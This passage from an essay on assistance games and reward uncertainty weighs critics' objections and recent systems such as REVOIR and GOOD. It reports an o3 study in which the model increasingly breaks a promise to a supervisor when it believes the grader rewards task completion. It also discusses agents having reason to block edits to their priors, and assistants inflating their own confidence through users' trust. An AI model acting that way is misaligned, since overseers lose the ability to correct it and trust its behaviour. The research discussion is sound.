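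In the invented desk example, $F$ gives shredding a score of 0.4 if the robot never asked, 0.9 if the owner said the papers were waste, and −5.1 if the owner said they were needed. A robot that maximizes these fixed numbers will ask first and respect the answer. The fixed-objective robots in the earlier comparisons didn't do this because their rewards depended on what happened to the papers and not on what the owner had said.

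The charge counts against Russell only if all fixed criteria cause the same trouble. The desk example shows that they don't, because a criterion that depends on what people say and do leads to different behavior from one that doesn't.

The objection that the specification problem is only renamed is stronger when people want to change the criterion itself. An agent that maximizes $F$ has a reason to stop people from editing its prior or its model of humans, which is the worry behind fully updated deference.

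### Guessing a root or writing an algorithm

Scott Alexander made the objection about priors and human models in Astral Codex Ten. Having an AI learn preferences was meant to spare people from having to write them in correctly the first time, but he argued that somebody still has to get the rules for working out those preferences right the first time.

Russell answered by comparing the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Instead of guessing the root in your head, you could write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. By Alexander's reasoning, this only moves the problem up a level, as does all of computer science. But the algorithm takes a few lines, while the root has about 500 billion digits before the decimal point.

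Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He thinks a rule for correctly learning all human preferences could almost certainly be written as a much shorter program than the preferences themselves. But he added that nobody knows such a rule, and that it may be too complex for a person to write in twenty lines of code. He expects any rule that people try to state in English to be either too vague to mean anything or deadly.

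Both can be right, because a short answer can still be hard to find. A ten-character password is much shorter than the files it protects, but that doesn't make it easy to guess.

A standard method for finding square roots also shows which mistakes a learning rule can correct. To find the square root of 2, the method starts with any positive guess $x$, replaces it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$, and repeats. Even a first guess of 100 reaches 1.4142 after nine rounds. A first guess of zero fails because $2/x$ is then undefined. If the programmer divides the sum by 3 instead of 2, the method settles on 1 from any positive guess, and more rounds only bring it closer to that wrong answer. In this analogy, the first guess and the averaging rule correspond to the AI's prior and its model of the human.

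Russell's comparison to square roots works less well for checking the answer. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but an inferred reward can't be checked from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward fits any behavior if the model of the human is free to vary.

In a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, Rohin Shah gave a similar reason for rejecting reward uncertainty as a plan for superintelligent AI. Shah thinks it is hard to write a prior guaranteed to include the truth, and also hard to get the human model right, because a designer can't find out from facts about the world how strongly an observation supports one reward over another. The post's author agreed about the human model but wasn't convinced that the difficulty was prohibitive.

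Shah also acknowledged that the agent doesn't have to get everything right. A household robot that never finds the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly. Designing such an agent is therefore easier than writing a perfect reward, but a fixed reward for cleaning doesn't have to be perfect either.

### Tests for progress

Restating a problem is progress if it leaves less work to do or makes mistakes less serious. Signs of progress would be a shorter specification, errors that evidence can correct, milder failures, and new predictions or designs.

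Reward uncertainty can make the specification shorter. Suppose the desk robot watches for ten signals, such as a shout or a sticky note, each of which is either present or absent. A designer who writes a separate score for shredding after every combination of signals needs 1,024 numbers. If the signals are independent given what the owner wants, the designer could instead write 25 numbers: a prior, two probabilities per signal, and the four rewards for shredding and leaving. The designer could also replace the 1,024 scores with one weight per signal, but choosing good weights would require estimating the same probabilities.

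Some errors also become correctable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell said that getting physics wrong is much better than getting the objective wrong, at least by default. A system can observe the effects of its actions and correct its model of physics, but nothing it observes will show that its objective is wrong.

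Reward uncertainty lets evidence correct part of the objective. A desk robot whose prior was ten times too low lost almost nothing as long as it could ask. But evidence doesn't correct a prior of zero, and it usually doesn't correct a bad model of the human, so the designer is still responsible for avoiding both errors, as they were for the whole objective when it was fixed.

It is much less clear that failures become milder. The desk robot with a prior of zero did exactly as badly as the fixed-objective robot, and the one that had its owner's habits backwards could do worse. In Carey's games, a sign error was as damaging to an uncertain agent as to a fixed-objective one. The simulations with wrong human models mostly produced small losses, but they didn't include a fixed-objective agent for comparison.

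The evidence that assistance games make new predictions is mixed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they predict many of the failures of today's language-model agents. Early in a conversation, these agents often assume too confidently that they know what the user wants and never recover, as we would expect of an agent that doesn't track its uncertainty. But other researchers had already observed these failures, and poor memory or poor training could also explain them.

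The evidence for new designs is stronger. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took REVOIR's rule for when to ask a question from the theory of assistance games and the value of information. In the household tests, REVOIR beat a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Somebody could have invented the same rule without assistance games, since the value of information is a much older idea, but the other methods in the comparison didn't use it.

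### Can a language model supply the prior?

When Russell and his colleagues first proposed assistance games, a designer would have had to write most of the prior by hand. Developers have since trained language models on large amounts of writing about what people want. If such a model can supply a reasonable prior, the objection that priors are too hard to write is much weaker.

REVOIR gets its list of possible meanings, their weights and its model of the user from language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that the prior and the estimates of how likely a user is to say something may be unreliable. They ask the language model for a score in words because the probabilities it assigns to text often shift with typos and length, which have nothing to do with what the user wants.

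Language models can also narrow down what a demonstration means. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify, from a demonstration and an instruction, which parts of the scene don't matter. Training then penalizes the learned reward for depending on those parts. This addresses the problem that many rewards fit the same demonstration, but the common sense that rules some of them out now comes from the language model.

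Ma and colleagues use a language model to loosen the requirement that the designer list every candidate goal in advance. Their system, GOOD, keeps a list of goals, written in plain words, that can grow during a conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for twelve people, and later rule out dairy. The language model adds and removes goals, and compares two sets of goals at a time to judge which is more likely.

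In one version, GOOD converts the results of these comparisons into a win rate and acts on the sets of goals that win often and consistently. The win rate measures the model's opinion, which may differ from the probability that the user has those goals. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that it settles on the right answer, but it can add a goal that nobody thought of at the start.

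For the desk robot, a language model would probably know that people sometimes need the papers on their desks. That would prevent the designer's mistake of leaving out the "needed" column, but the model still wouldn't know whether this owner needs this pile.

A language model can also get the prior wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model wrote a reward formula for a simulated walking task. The formula correctly rewarded forward speed, an upright posture and torso height. But it also penalized walking faster than one meter per second and standing taller than 1.2 meters, although neither was wrong in this task, and the resulting prior rewarded not walking.

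The learning system started from this reward and learned a correction to it. Because it had to cancel part of the prior before it could make progress, it learned more slowly than it did from a crude prior that rewarded only an upright torso. A fixed-objective agent would have kept the faulty formula, so this is a small example of feedback correcting a bad prior. On a different benchmark, the language model's reward was the best of the three priors tested.

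Language models help designers of fixed-objective agents too. A designer could use one to estimate what people want, inspect the estimate, and write it into the agent as a fixed reward. The uncertain agent would still have the advantage of learning what a particular person wants, but a better starting guess would leave it less to learn.

### What if there is no true reward?

Russell's comparison with square roots holds only if there is a right answer to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that there is one. One reason is David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be done, so records of human choices can't establish what people ought to value. Another is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri adds that any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world as AI changes it.

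If Berlin is right, the true utility function that an assistance game tries to learn doesn't exist. The agent can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it assumes they have one. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* raised a related doubt earlier, based on proofs by ethicists that no formal definition of a good outcome can satisfy several plausible principles at once.

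This is a problem for the comparison between the two agents as well as for Russell's design, because the comparison scores both agents by the true reward. One way to avoid this is to score them separately on each thing the person cares about, such as privacy and complete records in the earlier bank statement example. One agent is then clearly better than the other only if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one.

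Spizzirri replies that keeping several aims only postpones the difficulty, because the agent eventually has to choose an action. It must then weigh the aims against each other, choose arbitrarily or leave the choice to a person. Spizzirri thinks leaving every choice to people doesn't scale. Leaving the choice to a person works well enough for a few piles of paper, and an uncertain robot has a reason to do so. The designer of a fixed-objective robot would have to choose one weighting of privacy against keeping records for all the piles before seeing any of them.

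Hadfield-Menell makes a more modest claim about what the agent has to learn. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that the idea of having preferences is in a sense a useful fiction, and described $\theta$ as encoding what you would like the system to do. An owner can want a robot to keep a certain pile of papers without a complete ranking of everything in life. The lack of such a ranking becomes a bigger problem as a system takes on decisions that involve more of a person's values.

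One of Spizzirri's examples is harder to answer. As an AI assistant becomes part of someone's life, they come to trust it so much that they approve actions they would never have approved otherwise. If the assistant treats approval as evidence of what the person wants, it will become more confident because of a change it caused. The assistant could allow for its own influence, but only if someone had included that influence in its model of the human.

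Spizzirri objects mainly to *closure*, the paper's term for the point at which a specification stops being revised by what it governs. Spizzirri calls Russell's approach a genuine improvement that reduces closure without eliminating it. The agent can revise its estimate of a person's utility function, but not the assumption that utility functions are the right way to describe values.

Spizzirri also rejects the reply that developers can keep retraining the system, because it still pursues a fixed target between updates. The alternative would be a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, but Spizzirri calls it an open empirical question whether this would work. The paper favors uncertain agents over fixed-objective ones but denies that they solve the specification problem.

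### Can anyone train an agent to want this?

The practical objection is that nobody could give a modern AI this objective even if the prior and human model were perfect. Alexander explains that engineers have used inverse reinforcement learning to fly model helicopters, with a program that estimates a few unknown numbers from a skilled pilot's flying. But developers train today's AI by adjusting a neural network toward whatever behavior scores well, and that process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about what people want. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to give an AI even a simple conditional goal, such as making staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise.

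Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. He pointed out that AlphaZero still searches through possible moves like an old-fashioned game-playing program. Yudkowsky granted that people can train some systems that appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but he doubted this would carry over to general intelligence. He said nobody knows how to aim such a system at real paperclips rather than at a webcam image of them.

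Later work supports both. AssistanceZero is the kind of hybrid Russell had in mind, but it learned in a game where the computer already had the blueprint. REVOIR needs no training, because an ordinary procedure outside the language model compares asking with acting. People can therefore build systems that carry out the calculation, but the components are neural networks, and the designer has to trust that they estimate what the person wants and don't pursue something else.

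Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its users and developers wanted, or what would be rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scored its answers. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what people intended.

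The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a world in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing tasks. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

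| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed little during training.

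The late model resembles a reward-uncertain agent in some ways. It has beliefs about what earns reward, and its behavior changes when those beliefs do. But it is learning what the grader rewards, and people's wishes matter to it mainly when the grader rewards satisfying them. A desk robot like this would keep the needed papers if it thought the grader checked the owner's answer, and shred them if it thought the grader checked only for a clear desk. In either case, it could ask all the right questions during training.

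This supports the practical charge, at least for training of this kind. But the evidence comes mainly from coding tasks, and the upward trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the invented documents favored one side. The experiment also doesn't show what happens after safety training, or rule out that some method could teach a model to pursue what people want.

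Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on human feedback. That holds when the trainer has the true reward, as in their Minecraft experiments. But nobody has a complete specification of what a real person wants, so a developer training an assistant for real work needs some kind of grader, and the model could learn to satisfy the grader instead of the person.

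The practical objection applies to fixed-objective agents too. If training doesn't reliably give a model the objective its developers intended, it may not reliably produce an agent that pursues a written reward either. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer a fixed objective. But it makes comparing the two designs less informative about models trained this way, since they might fit neither design.

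### A definition or a blueprint

Some people who developed or defended assistance games don't present them as a finished method. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell called the original model "a definition of how a human and a robot system together can be rational". Shah has written that it isn't a blueprint for an aligned AI. He compares it to expected utility theory, which helps us understand people even though people don't maximize expected utility.

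Paul Christiano has suggested that a critic might better describe the model as a restatement of the problem. It could still be a good way to explain the problem to AI researchers, but people should then compare it with other statements of the problem rather than with proposed solutions.

The definition changes what researchers measure. Hadfield-Menell points out that AI systems have always had designers who write an objective, watch what happens, and then change the objective or the algorithm. Researchers used to leave this process out of their theories and study only the machine. An assistance game includes the person, so a machine that perfectly pursues a badly written objective counts as a failure.

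Calling the model a definition is a good answer to the complaint that it doesn't solve everything, but it gives up some of what Russell claims. He argues that machines built this way will behave better, and a definition doesn't make any machine safer.

Hadfield-Menell accepted this in an interview with Filan (2021). He called assistance games mainly an analytical tool, and said that building current AI systems as solutions to them wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk. Advanced systems would need to track kinds of uncertainty that the inference methods of the time couldn't handle. But he expected nearer-term benefits, such as letting a company like Facebook give its recommendation system richer goals than users' clicks.

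Lawrence Chan's work shows how hard it can be to turn a definition into a usable method. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), which Chan co-wrote, studies a person who has to try things to find out what they like. At each step, the person suggests an action, the robot takes that action or a different one, and the person sees how good the result is. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan says the main result is a proof that modeling the person's learning can be important. A robot that ignores this learning may prevent the person from ever discovering their own preferences.

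That is a real prediction, and the standard assistance game can't produce it because it assumes people already know what they want. But Chan's team found good robot policies by training a neural network on the whole problem, which left open how to build the insight into an ordinary algorithm. Chan now thinks the paper would have been stronger with a simple test on real human data.

Chan's retrospective on the project's history is harsher. Chan writes that almost nobody in AI safety built on the paper and that assistance games were never widely taken up. They are difficult to apply to large models, and Chan also thinks they weren't very fruitful as theory.

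If the only problem with assistance games was that they were too hard to compute, better methods could revive them, and there are signs of this. AssistanceZero, GOOD and REVOIR all appeared in 2025 or 2026, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report that planning in these games is still intractable while a robot is running, except in special cases like the one they solved.

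Faster computers won't help if the theory is unfruitful. The recent systems are some evidence that it is fruitful, since their designers used it to decide what the machine should track and when it should ask. But GOOD and REVOIR were tested mainly with language models playing the users, so it isn't yet clear whether they can infer what real people want.
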